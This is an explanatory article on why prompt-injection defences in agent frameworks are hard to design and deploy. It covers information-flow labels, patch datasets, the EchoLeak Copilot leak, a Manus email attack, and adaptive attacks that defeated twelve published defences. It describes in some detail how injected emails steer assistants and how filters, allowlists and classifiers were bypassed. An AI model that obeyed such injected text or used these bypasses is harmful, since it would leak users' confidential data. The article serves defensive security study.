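# Why security patches for prompt injection in agent frameworks are hard to design and deploy

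## How an agent framework works, and the three parts a fix can touch

An agent framework is a software library that lets a language model use tools. The framework builds the model's input, runs the tools the model calls (such as a mail client, a file search or a database query) and returns the results to the model. LangChain and AutoGen are well-known examples. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Framework projects release patches against prompt injection as they do against other security flaws, but these patches are unusually hard to get right because the weakness is in how the model processes text, and the framework can only work around it.

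Several people may have to act before a fix takes effect. A maintainer looks after the framework's code and releases new versions. An application developer builds a product on the framework, picks its tools and supplies the credentials they run under. The user gives the product tasks and sometimes has to approve its actions. A maintainer's patch protects nobody until the application developer installs it, and some fixes also require the developer or the user to change something.

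### One turn of the loop

Agents of this kind run a short cycle, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The framework first builds the prompt, a single string containing a system message (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each tool and its arguments, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The model reads this string and produces tokens, which are small pieces of text. The tokens form either an answer for the user or a tool call, written in a fixed format so that the framework can extract the tool's name and arguments.

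At this stage the tool call is only a request, and the software around the model decides whether to run it. If the software runs the call, it appends the result to the history, builds a longer prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer.

Each prompt contains the whole history, so an email the agent read in its second step is still there when the model picks an action in the sixth. Ordinary code outside the model determines whether a tool runs. A rule in that code gives the same result every time for the same inputs, which can't be guaranteed for a model's output.

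### Direct and indirect injection

Hostile text can enter this cycle by two routes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, defines both in *LLM01*, an entry in an older edition of its risk list. An injection is direct when a malicious user overrides or extracts the system prompt, and indirect when the text arrives from an outside source that the attacker controls, such as a web page or an email.

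Indirect prompt injection is usually more dangerous than direct injection for an agent with tools. A user who types hostile text into their own assistant can at most misuse the access that the developer gave them. But an attacker who sends a hostile email to another person's assistant may be able to use that person's mailbox and files without having an account on the system.

### Why the database repair does not carry over

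SQL injection is an older, similar attack on programs that build a database query by pasting a visitor's input into it. If the input contains query syntax, the database runs it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with placeholders and sends the values separately. The database determines what the command is before it handles the values, so it treats any query syntax in them as data.

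In a December 2025 post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns against expecting the same fix to work for prompt injection. He writes that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside a language model, "only ever 'next token'". The model receives the system message, the request and the email as one sequence and predicts what comes next from all of it. Frameworks mark which part came from whom, and model developers train their models to respect these marks. But the marks are also tokens, and training makes the model more likely to respect them without guaranteeing that it will.

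David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in the classical case, but he doubts that anyone can fully fix it in a language model. He advises developers to reduce the chance and the impact of an attack, or to drop the use case if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His judgement is hedged ("very possible") and concerns current models, so it does not prove that no future design could separate instructions from data.

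OWASP takes much the same position in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, published in August. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools, OWASP finds no clean equivalent to a parameterised query in the list's entry on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the advice that follows is to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

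OWASP ranked prompt injection first for the third time, but on incident counts alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, could classify 6,639 of them, and gave that record a quarter of the weight in the ranking, with a vote of practitioners making up the rest. OWASP attributes the low count to the effort teams already put into defence. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if investigators filed incidents involving injected agents under "excessive agency", the category for software that can do more than it should. The way models read text is a stronger reason to take the problem seriously than the incident count.

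### A hostile email, and three places to stop it

Suppose an assistant can read and send mail and search the user's files. The user asks it to summarise this week's messages about a project and send the summary to a manager (Costa and colleagues use a similar task). One of the messages is from a stranger, who has written some ordinary text and, below it, a paragraph asking the assistant to send a contract from the user's files to an outside address.

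The framework reads the mail and adds it to the history. The next prompt contains both the user's request and the stranger's, and the model may act on both. If it does, no component has malfunctioned in the usual sense, because the mail tool read mail, the search tool found a file and the sending tool sent a well-formed message.

A maintainer could first change the prompt construction, the code that joins all these pieces into one text. The new version wraps each email in markers and adds a sentence telling the model to treat the text between them as untrusted content, to be used as information and never as instructions. This alters only one template, and most applications would work as before. David C agrees that marking data in this way makes injection harder. He is much warier of a blocklist, a filter that refuses known hostile phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.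 But the markers are only more text in the same sequence, so the model may still follow instructions in the email.

The second part a fix can touch is the tool interface, which consists of the name, description, arguments and return value through which the model uses a tool. The mail tool currently returns plain text. A new version could return each message with its provenance, a record of where the data came from. Costa and colleagues do this with a metadata field, which can cover a whole result or a single part of it. A message number assigned by the user's own mail server can then count as trusted while the body of the same message does not. This change may break application code that expects plain text. Every tool also has to fill in the field correctly, including tools that the maintainer did not write. The field can help stop an attack only if other code reads it.

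That other code is part of the permissions, the rules and credentials that decide which tool calls run. Here, the rule would stop the assistant from sending mail on its own authority once untrusted content has entered the history. David C relays a version of this idea from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's mail could not send mail from the user's account, because the stranger cannot.

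Costa and colleagues make the rule exact by labeling each piece of data T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted, which they write T ⊔ U = U. Before a consequential call, the framework combines the call's label with the labels of all its arguments, and runs the call only if the result is T. In the example, the user's request is T and the stranger's email is U, so the history that contains both is U. The model's next output inherits that label, and the framework blocks the send regardless of how persuasive the email was.

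They pair this with a second rule, about secrecy. Each document has a list of people who may read it, and a message may go out only if every recipient is on that list. This would keep the contract from the stranger even without the first rule. On its own, the second rule limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent it. The stranger could still get the assistant to send the manager something false.

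### Why the permission rule needs the provenance

Without labels, the check before sending can inspect little more than the recipient and the body text, and a message that the user wanted may look just like one that the stranger wanted. An allowlist, which permits named actions and refuses the rest, does not separate them, because the assistant needs permission to send mail to do its job. In a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel said that allowlists made exploitation easier in some attacks because the commands that the agent needed already had approval.

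The framework could instead ask the user before sending each message. Many products do something like this, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such prompts and that attackers can talk them into agreeing. Alternatively, the framework could use a very crude form of provenance, the name of the tool, and forbid sending messages after any use of the mail reader. That would stop the stranger, but it would also block the user's own request to read mail and then send a summary of it.

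Finer labels, which mark colleagues' messages as trusted and only the stranger's as untrusted, help until the text passes through the model. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary tracking fails at that point. A conventional program copies a value from one memory location to another, and a tracker can follow the copies. A language model rewrites the text, so a summary or translation may keep the stranger's meaning but none of the stranger's words, and comparing strings then finds no match.

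An email can also influence which tool the agent chooses without any of the email's content appearing in the tool's arguments. Or the agent may save a note to its memory and act on it days later, in a session whose log has no trace of the original message. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds an even harder case, where the hostile text biases the model's judgement without containing an instruction.

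Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which tries to recover these links. It compares meanings as well as words, keeps records across sessions, and tests for hidden influence by checking whether the action would still have happened without a suspect source. On 400 scenarios it scored 0.928 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, against 0.522 for FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built. However, Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint looks for. NeuroTaint also works from logs after the run, so it would identify the stranger's email as the cause only after the contract had been sent.

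To block a message before it is sent, a framework has to be cautious. FIDES treats a model's output as depending on everything the model read, so it gives the output the least trusted label among those inputs. One message from a stranger therefore makes the whole history untrusted, and FIDES blocks the user's summary.

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues, changes prompt construction by replacing the untrusted message in the main model's prompt with a variable name. The model can then have the variable's content sent to the manager without reading it. When the task calls for a summary, a second model with no tools reads the message, and its output goes into another variable. (CaMeL, a related research system, separates the plan from untrusted data more strictly.) The tool interface also changes, because an argument can now be a variable name that the framework replaces with the content just before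 the call. The permission rule must check arguments separately, requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted body. The stranger's text may still influence the summary the manager receives, but the stranger can no longer choose the recipient or the file.

Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections, give some idea of what happens when one part is missing. FIDES stopped every attack in the suite when it had suitable policies. When the policy checks were off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tried, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. With the checks on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic design that hides nothing. Costa and colleagues were testing their own system, on one benchmark and with models that are now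 old, but both findings are what one would expect from the mechanism.

Strict policies reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They object that this figure compares an agent working with no human help to an undefended one that would constantly ask for approval in a real product. Their own design writes each tool's policy into its description, so the model can plan around it, and lets the user vouch for a piece of data once. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of ten separate actions. This design needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, but a user who vouches for the wrong email turns off the protection for that email.

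### The claim that the cases will test

Many fixes are much simpler than this. If the sending tool would attach any file on the computer, a maintainer could limit it to one folder by changing one function, and a test could confirm that the flaw was gone. But that repairs only one flaw, and the wider class includes every case where text written by an outsider steers any of the agent's tools. The claim is that a fix for the whole class has to change prompt construction, the tool interface and permissions together. The permission rule depends on knowing where text came from, which becomes unclear once the model has read it, and keeping the text away from the model means building the prompt differently.

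The one easy exception is to remove the sending tool, which works but gives up half of what the user asked for. A project that closed the whole class of vulnerabilities by changing only one of the three parts, and kept its agent useful, would count against the claim. If the claim holds, the difficulty is partly coordination, because the maintainer writes the code that builds the prompt, the application developer chooses the tools and credentials, and the user answers the approval requests.

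## What 41 patched vulnerabilities show about the size and failure of fixes

If fixing prompt injection requires changing several parts of a framework at once, released patches should be large and spread over many files. We can check this against LiLCVE, a 2026 dataset of 41 vulnerabilities that depend on a language model, each with its patch. (The name joins "LLM-in-the-loop" to CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability.) The typical patch is about three times as long as one for a flaw in similar software that needs no model, but at least half of the 41 change only a single file.

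### Which flaws the dataset contains

The researchers started from 2,888 vulnerability records and kept 116 that had a code patch and that they could reproduce. Most of the affected software came from Huntr, a platform that pays people who report flaws in AI software. In 41 of the 116 cases, the attack works only because the model produces some output and the program acts on it. The other 75 flaws are also in software built around language models, but an attacker can exploit them without the model, for instance by sending the server a file path that it fails to check. Such projects have many ordinary web flaws, so readers would learn little about prompt injection from a count that mixed the two groups.

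The 41 vulnerabilities fall into five categories by sink, the point where the model's output takes effect. In 20 cases the program runs code the model wrote, and in seven it runs a database query the model wrote. In another seven the output selects a privileged tool or fills in its arguments, as with the email assistant. In four, a web page displays the model's output without sanitizing it, and in the last three the fault is in the code that parses the output or passes it on.

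Almost half the vulnerabilities in the dataset involve running generated code, which many agents never do. Only seven fall in the category closest to the email assistant.

### The patches are longer but stay in one place

| Official patches | Model needed (41) | Model not needed (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed | 43 | 14 |
| Mean lines changed | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| Median separate blocks of changes | 3 | 2 |
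| Median files changed | 1 | 1 |

The researchers read every changed block in the patches for the 41 flaws, and all of them were in code that handles the boundary between the model and the rest of the program. The extra lines therefore go into a more elaborate check at that boundary. This is evidence against any simple claim that these fixes are invasive. A maintainer can review 43 lines in one file in an afternoon, and an application developer may not notice the change.

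However, the dataset favours small patches because it includes only flaws with a code patch. It leaves out flaws that maintainers never fixed and those they handled only with a warning in the documentation.

The tests narrow the sample further. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the researchers tested each patch by feeding the program a fixed malicious output instead of calling a live model. This simulated an injection that had already succeeded, and they checked whether harm followed. They kept a test only if the attack worked on the old version and failed on the official fix. If a maintainer had only changed the prompt construction, by wrapping untrusted content in markers, the flaw could not have qualified, because the replayed output would have been as harmful as before.

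All 41 official patches therefore act after the model has produced its output. Each one closes a particular sink but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. The patches show that closing one sink usually takes only a local change. Closing the whole class of vulnerabilities may still require a redesign, but the patches can't confirm this, because such a redesign would be unlikely to appear in this kind of dataset.

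### What happened when automated tools tried to write the fixes

The researchers also gave the flaws to automated repair tools, which use a language model to find a fault and write a patch. They paired five tools (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5), for 20 configurations. Each configuration received a description of each flaw drawn from public advisories and issue reports, with any details of the fix removed. AutoCodeRover and Agentless handle only Python, so they attempted 35 of the 41 flaws.

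A patch counted as a success if the software still built and passed two sets of tests. The security tests replayed the known exploit and variants of it with the same root cause. The function tests checked that legitimate uses still worked, and the researchers kept only tests that passed both before and after the official fix.

On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model and about 36.6% of those that don't. (The published totals for two of the Aider configurations seem to be swapped, which doesn't affect the average.) A successful repair cost between $0.07 and $10.11, with no consistent difference between the two groups of flaws.

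The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, in which the odds of a successful repair were 0.578 times as high for flaws that need a model as for other flaws (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.957). Controlling separately for the repair tool, programming language, severity or year of disclosure barely changed the estimate. Controlling for all of them together raised it to 0.776, but the researchers give no interval for that figure. Some of the gap may therefore come from other differences between the two groups of flaws.

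The categories differ much more than the two groups do:

| Where the model's output takes effect | Flaws | Most that any configuration repaired | Configurations that repaired none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 20 | 15 | 0 of 20 |
| Generated database query | 7 | 2 | 9 of 20 |
| Choice of tool or arguments | 7 | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Display of output | 4 | 1 | 15 of 20 |
| Parsing or passing on output | 3 | 3 | 1 of 20 |

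For OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, which did best overall, the gap between the two groups almost disappears. It repaired 22 of the 41 flaws (54%) and 42 of the other 75 (56%). But 15 of its 22 successes were in generated code, and it repaired only five of the 18 flaws that involve queries, tool choices or display. The researchers guess that a call that runs code and the right place to repair it are both easy to find in the source. A patch for a tool call has to block unsafe actions and allow safe ones, and nothing in the code marks which actions are safe. The numbers per category are very small, but this explanation fits the case of the email assistant.

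A maintainer who knows the project would presumably have a higher success rate than these repair tools. The tools would presumably also do better with newer models, since the five tools averaged 36% with GPT-5.2-Codex and 10% with GPT-4o. The ways the attempts failed are probably more informative than the number that failed.

The tools could usually either stop the attack or keep the software working, but they had difficulty doing both with the same patch. They made 772 attempts on the 41 flaws, and 571 failed. In 102 of the failures, the tool produced no usable patch. Of the other 469, 72.3% passed one set of tests and failed the other. This group included 219 patches that kept the software working but left it open to at least one version of the attack, and 120 that stopped the attack but broke something legitimate. The remaining 130 failed both sets of tests.

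### A keyword filter and the database's own check

One of the two failures that the researchers describe in detail concerns LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to a user's data. Its JSONalyze query engine answers questions about structured data by having the model write a SQL query, which the SQLite database then runs. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-12911 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the engine create files of the attacker's choosing or stop working. The query could create the files through a legitimate SQLite command that attaches another database file to the current session.

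The repair tool wrote a filter that refused any query containing a dangerous word. This stopped the attack, but the filter also refused harmless queries on data with a column named "attach", because a word filter can't distinguish a command from a name.

According to the LiLCVE paper, the official patch used SQLite's authoriser, a function that a program can register and that SQLite calls while preparing a statement. SQLite passes the function each action the statement would take, such as reading a column or attaching a file, and the function allows or denies it. SQLite has already parsed the query by then, so it has determined whether "attach" is a command. The patch denies attaching files and allows ordinary reads.

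As with a parameterised query, the program relies on how the database itself parses the text. This works here because SQL has a fixed grammar and the engine never needs to perform the harmful action. It would not stop a query that reads the wrong person's records, because the authoriser would treat it like any other read. To refuse that query, the program would have to check whose request it was serving.

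LlamaIndex's own documentation describes a different fix, in which the maintainers moved the engine from the core library to a separate experimental package. The old class now only raises an error, with a message that gives the new location and warns that the engine "allows for arbitrary file creation" and belongs in a secure environment. Both accounts may be true if the maintainers also added the authoriser at some point. But the warning would be odd if the engine could no longer create files, so it isn't clear that the flaw is closed for people who use the experimental version.

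The move was also a breaking change, so it created work for developers that the number of changed lines doesn't measure. An application that used the old class fails after the upgrade until its developer installs the new package and edits the code. Even that may not have been enough at first, because the changelog for version 0.5.2 of LlamaIndex's experimental package lists a fix for import errors in the same engine.

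Application developers also had trouble telling whether they had the fix. NVD lists the fixed version as 0.5.1, while GitLab's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025), an advisory for the main llama-index package, lists 0.12.3. LlamaIndex ships as several packages with separate version numbers, and 0.5.1 looks like a version of the experimental package. A developer running version 0.12.2 of the main package who read only the NVD entry could easily have thought they already had the fix.

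### A chat page with two routes to the screen

The other failed repair was for CVE-2024-3402, a flaw in ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatting with language models. The interface displayed the model's output as HTML, using a component from the Gradio library with sanitization turned off. A script in the output could therefore be stored with the conversation and run later in the browser of anyone who opened it.

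The repair tool added code to neutralise HTML in the loop that converts messages for display. This blocked three of the attack variants. But if a message had already been converted, the program detected its wrapping and returned it before reaching the new code. The attack in the remaining security test used this route and succeeded. The official patch turned cleaning back on in the component that displays messages, so they are cleaned whichever route they take.

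Here the sink has an advantage over the model's output, because every message has to pass through the sink. But an agent with a dozen tools has at least a dozen sinks instead of one, and some of them belong to other people's software. Even at the right sink, deciding what to block is harder when the program is supposed to display rich content, because the fix must remove scripts but keep the tables and links that users want. This may be why 15 of the 20 configurations repaired none of the display flaws.

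### How often maintainers' own fixes failed

LiLCVE can't show how good the official patches are, because it includes only tests that those patches passed. Shen, Dai and colleagues studied patch quality in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a 2025 software engineering conference paper. They searched the CVE database and the advisories and public issue lists of the 50 most popular agent projects on GitHub, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and collected 221 vulnerabilities. Unlike LiLCVE, this collection includes unfixed flaws and remedies other than code patches.

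Maintainers had taken no action on 62 of the 221 flaws. They had tried to fix the other 159, half of them within 11 days. Shen and colleagues judged that 104 of the 159 were no longer exploitable under any circumstances, 43 still were, and 12 were safe only if the person deploying the software configured it properly. They count those 12 as successes and so report that 73% of the attempts worked, but the figure is 65% without them.

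Failed fixes were concentrated in flaws where a model's output goes straight into a tool. Shen and colleagues found 52 such flaws, and for 24 of them (46%) the maintainers had attempted a fix that left the flaw exploitable. The same was true of only 19 of the other 169 (11%). This is better evidence that flaws involving a model are hard to fix than the repair experiment is, because these were real fixes by people who knew the code. But the results depend on Shen and colleagues' own labelling of what remained exploitable.

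Of the 43 failed fixes, 24 were filters that did not cover every form of the attack, and another 17 only published a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. Filtering was by far the most common remedy overall, with 93 uses. Shen and colleagues attribute this to how little work it takes, since a maintainer can add a few conditions without restructuring anything. Most of those filters worked. A filter on file paths can enforce a clear rule, such as keeping every path inside one folder, but no such rule exists for a program the model has just written.

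LangChain's PALChain shows how such a filter can fail repeatedly. PALChain answered arithmetic and logic questions by running Python code that the model wrote, at first without checking it. After a researcher reported the problem, the maintainers made PALChain parse the code and reject a list of imports and function calls. Other researchers soon found a function missing from the list. The maintainers added it, and the researchers got around the list again by using the features that let Python code inspect its own objects. The maintainers then blocked the names of those features as well.

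Each of these patches was reasonable given the exploits known at the time, and each would probably have passed a test based on those exploits. The blocklist approach was at fault, because Python offers more ways to reach a dangerous function than anyone had listed. A LangChain developer eventually wrote in the public discussion that filters of this design were "impossible to guarantee", and the team moved PALChain to an experimental package. The maintainers of Langroid, another framework, had similar trouble with a code evaluator.

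### Blocking the exploit or keeping the feature

An allowlist that accepted only basic arithmetic would have been safer, but it would have removed the more general reasoning that made PALChain attractive. Shen and colleagues argue that maintainers of general-purpose agents resist such restrictions because open-endedness is what they are offering, and that there is no agreed way to tell a feature from a vulnerability in such a tool.

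MetaGPT is hard to patch because it writes software and then runs it to test it. A user may legitimately ask for a program that cleans up old files, and testing that program means deleting files. Forbidding deletion would prevent MetaGPT from doing this job, but allowing it lets injected instructions delete files too. One of its developers replied to a vulnerability report that there is "always a tradeoff between security and functionality".

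Other maintainers have concluded that the problem is not theirs to solve. When someone reported code execution in Langflow, a tool for assembling agents, a developer answered that even a sandbox would not be secure and that administrators should not let clients run code. A LlamaIndex developer said much the same about an earlier flaw in its text-to-SQL tools, writing that there "will ALWAYS be exploits" in such a feature and that application developers must use it safely. They have a point, because the application developer knows whether the tool will connect to a scratch database or to a company's payroll, and the library's maintainer doesn't. But many application developers have no security training and will leave the default settings unchanged.

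Shen and colleagues discuss two ways of easing the conflict. One is to run the generated code in a container, an isolated environment from which it can't reach the host machine. MetaGPT could then delete files freely, because they would be disposable. Containers suit tasks that leave nothing behind, such as a calculation or a test run, but help little when the task is meant to change something outside, such as a record in a live database. Starting a new container for every session is also expensive in a service with millions of users, and someone still has to decide whether the code inside may use the internet. Only two of the 159 attempted fixes used isolation, although many projects now offer a container as an option at installation.

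The other proposal is to replace broad tools with narrow ones. A data analysis agent, for example, would have separate tools for fetching data, processing it and drawing charts instead of a single tool that runs any code. A maintainer could then give network access only to the fetching tool. This would change both the tool interface and the permissions, so applications written for the single tool would also have to change. Someone would also have to work out in advance what the agent will need to do, which is feasible for data analysis but much less so for an agent whose users may ask for anything.

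## Microsoft 365 Copilot: labelling and filtering what enters the prompt

The patches in LiLCVE all work on the model's output. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and other office programs, also had a defence where text enters the prompt. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security got past that defence and two more behind it. They showed that an outsider could send an employee a single email and later receive confidential data from that employee's files. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

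### Three layers and one email

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from published material, without running their own tests. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about a project, Copilot would retrieve the stranger's email along with internal documents. The model would then follow the email's instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer would automatically request that address, as it would for any image, and the request would carry the data out without the employee clicking anything.

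Copilot had three protections against this. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, and a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. A content security policy allowed the page to load images and other material only from an allowlist of web domains.

The classifier missed the email because it read like a normal business request to a colleague. The link filter recognised links written in the usual way but missed an alternative syntax that the display also accepted. The content security policy blocked unknown domains but allowed a Microsoft service that fetched pages from elsewhere on request, and that service passed the data on.

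Only the classifier failed because of the way models process text. In a post on its defences, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The link filter and the content security policy were deterministic, but their guarantee covered only the link formats and domains that their programmers had considered, and both rules had a gap. The three layers also gave less protection than three defences might be expected to give, because the researchers could find a way past each one separately and then combine the bypasses in one email.

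Both gaps also appeared outside EchoLeak. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found an earlier Copilot leak in February 2024 that also started with an email and ended with data hidden in a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. The allowlist problem appeared again in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison (2026) traces the leak to a policy that allowed images from a Google domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, so an image request could send the user's mail to the attacker's form.

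### What Microsoft changed, and why customers had nothing to install

Microsoft had started the repair by April 2025 and deployed the full fix in May, about four months after Aim reported the flaw. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) copies, Microsoft states that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that nobody had exploited it and that users don't need to do anything. Microsoft doesn't explain what it changed.

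Reddy and Gujral report two changes, both from secondhand accounts. Copilot now strips the alternative link format and embedded images from outside content, which is a change to prompt construction. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, which is a change to permissions. Reddy and Gujral point out that the second change makes Copilot somewhat less useful, because it may ignore relevant information. For example, if a supplier has emailed a new delivery date, Copilot could still give the old one.

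The two changes make this leak much harder to repeat, but a model that reads a stranger's email may still follow instructions in it. Reddy and Gujral are inconsistent about how much better labelling would have helped. They write that a hard separation between outside and internal text could have blocked EchoLeak, but in their table of defences they mark labelled prompt sections as failing against the automatic leak. They expect controls such as a strict content security policy and human approval to stop it. The table is theoretical, but it seems more accurate than the text, since a label only makes the model less likely to obey, and a request that the browser blocks can't carry any data.

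Amazon chose a blunter fix for a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped displaying links. That avoids having to list every link format, but an assistant that searches company documents is less useful if it can't link to them.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so Microsoft could replace the code once for everybody, and customers had nothing to install. The public record for the flaw, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces, therefore carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Users of LlamaIndex, by contrast, had to work out which of several packages contained the fix. The Copilot flaw has a CVE, even though customers had no decision to make, because Microsoft undertook in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services. Cloud providers had previously published nothing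 about such flaws.

However, outsiders can't compare the old code with the new, so they have to take Microsoft's word for "fully mitigated". The claim may well be true of the reported attack. But *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later Copilot flaw in almost the same words Microsoft used for EchoLeak, again with no action required from customers. The description is too general to show whether the two flaws have the same cause.

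A framework maintainer can't repair a prompt this way. The framework runs on other people's machines, with models they choose, and each of the three common prompt-level fixes depends to some degree on the model.

### Marking untrusted text

The easiest fix, as in the email example, is to mark outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Microsoft calls its version Spotlighting and describes three modes. In the first, the framework puts a delimiter before and after the text. The delimiter is random because an attacker who knew it could write a false end marker into an email. In the second, called datamarking, the framework inserts a special symbol throughout the text, for instance between words. In the third, the framework encodes the text in a standard scheme such as Base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like the user's request. The system prompt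 explains the marking in all three modes.

The maintainer has to change the prompt template and add the transformation everywhere outside text can enter, including each tool result. If tools return plain strings with no record of where the text came from, the simplest option is to mark every tool result as untrusted, including the user's own calendar and notes.

Microsoft notes that the modes differ in how easy they are to implement, how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the task. A model that has to copy a file name or a line of code out of datamarked text may copy the symbols too, causing the next tool call to fail. Base64 makes text about a third longer, and the model must decode it correctly before it can use it. A smaller model may garble names and numbers that a large one decodes correctly, so a working application can start making mistakes when its developer switches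 to a cheaper model.

The instruction not to obey can also conflict with what the user wants. A user who asks a coding agent to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation wants it to take instructions from a file. The agent may refuse, or it may make an exception for the file and then have to judge which instructions in it are setup steps.

### Training the model to respect a data channel

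Delimiters rely on a model that hasn't been trained to treat them as a boundary. StruQ (short for "structured queries"), a 2024 design, adds that training. The surrounding software puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, divides them with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The model is then trained on examples with instructions planted in the data section, so that it learns to answer only the real instruction. Meta SecAlign, a 2025 successor, is a model already trained in a similar way.

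For a framework, this means a new message format with a place for data, and code that puts every tool result there. The format does little unless the model was trained to use it. An application developer who uses a provider's model usually can't retrain it and has to rely on whatever separation the provider has built. A framework that supports dozens of models could send them all the same format and protect only the users of the few trained on it.

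The extra training can also change how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, because a model that has learned to ignore instructions in data may ignore useful ones, such as a note in a spreadsheet that explains which column to use. The message format doesn't solve the provenance problem either. When the agent summarises a stranger's email, the framework still has to decide whether the summary belongs with the trusted text or in the data section.

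### Classifiers, and a warning that came too late

A classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that estimates whether a piece of text contains an injection. Adding one doesn't require changing the template or the main model. Microsoft sells a classifier called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. A framework has to call the classifier before adding the text to the prompt, and it needs a rule for handling flagged text. It can drop the text, stop the task or ask the user.

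If each check takes a tenth of a second, an agent that reads 30 documents in sequence takes three seconds longer. False alarms are a more serious problem. In a company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of them would hide 100 a day from the assistant, and users might never learn that a summary was incomplete. People who write about security would presumably have the most emails hidden, because their mail often contains examples of attacks.

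A check is also useless if the agent acts before the result arrives. Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account, had this problem in 2026. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs first sent it an email with hidden instructions in plain text. Manus began to follow them, but a security mechanism flagged the action as dangerous and interrupted it. The researchers then disguised harmless code with an obscure encoding. Manus decoded the code, ran it on its server, and only afterwards notified the user of something suspicious.

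The warning was correct, so a test that counted only detections would have scored this as a success. This could happen if the check runs alongside the agent to save time, or if it recognises the text only in its decoded form, when the agent is already running it. In the second case, a stronger model could make an existing filter less effective, because the model can read disguised text that the filter can't. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says that it is no longer exploitable.

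### Twelve published defences, tested again

Developers of all three kinds of fix have reported very low attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these figures come from the wrong kind of test. Developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, many of them older than the defence. A real attacker would study the defence and keep changing the attack until it worked.

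They retested 12 defences with attackers of this kind. Ten were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. For each defence, they kept to the original evaluation where they could, chose an automated attack that seemed likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

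| Defence against prompt injection | What it does | Attack success in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to respect a data section | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model in a similar way | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text | Over 90% each |
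| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2%. The defences against jailbreaks did no better than the others, with attack success rates between 96% and 100%.

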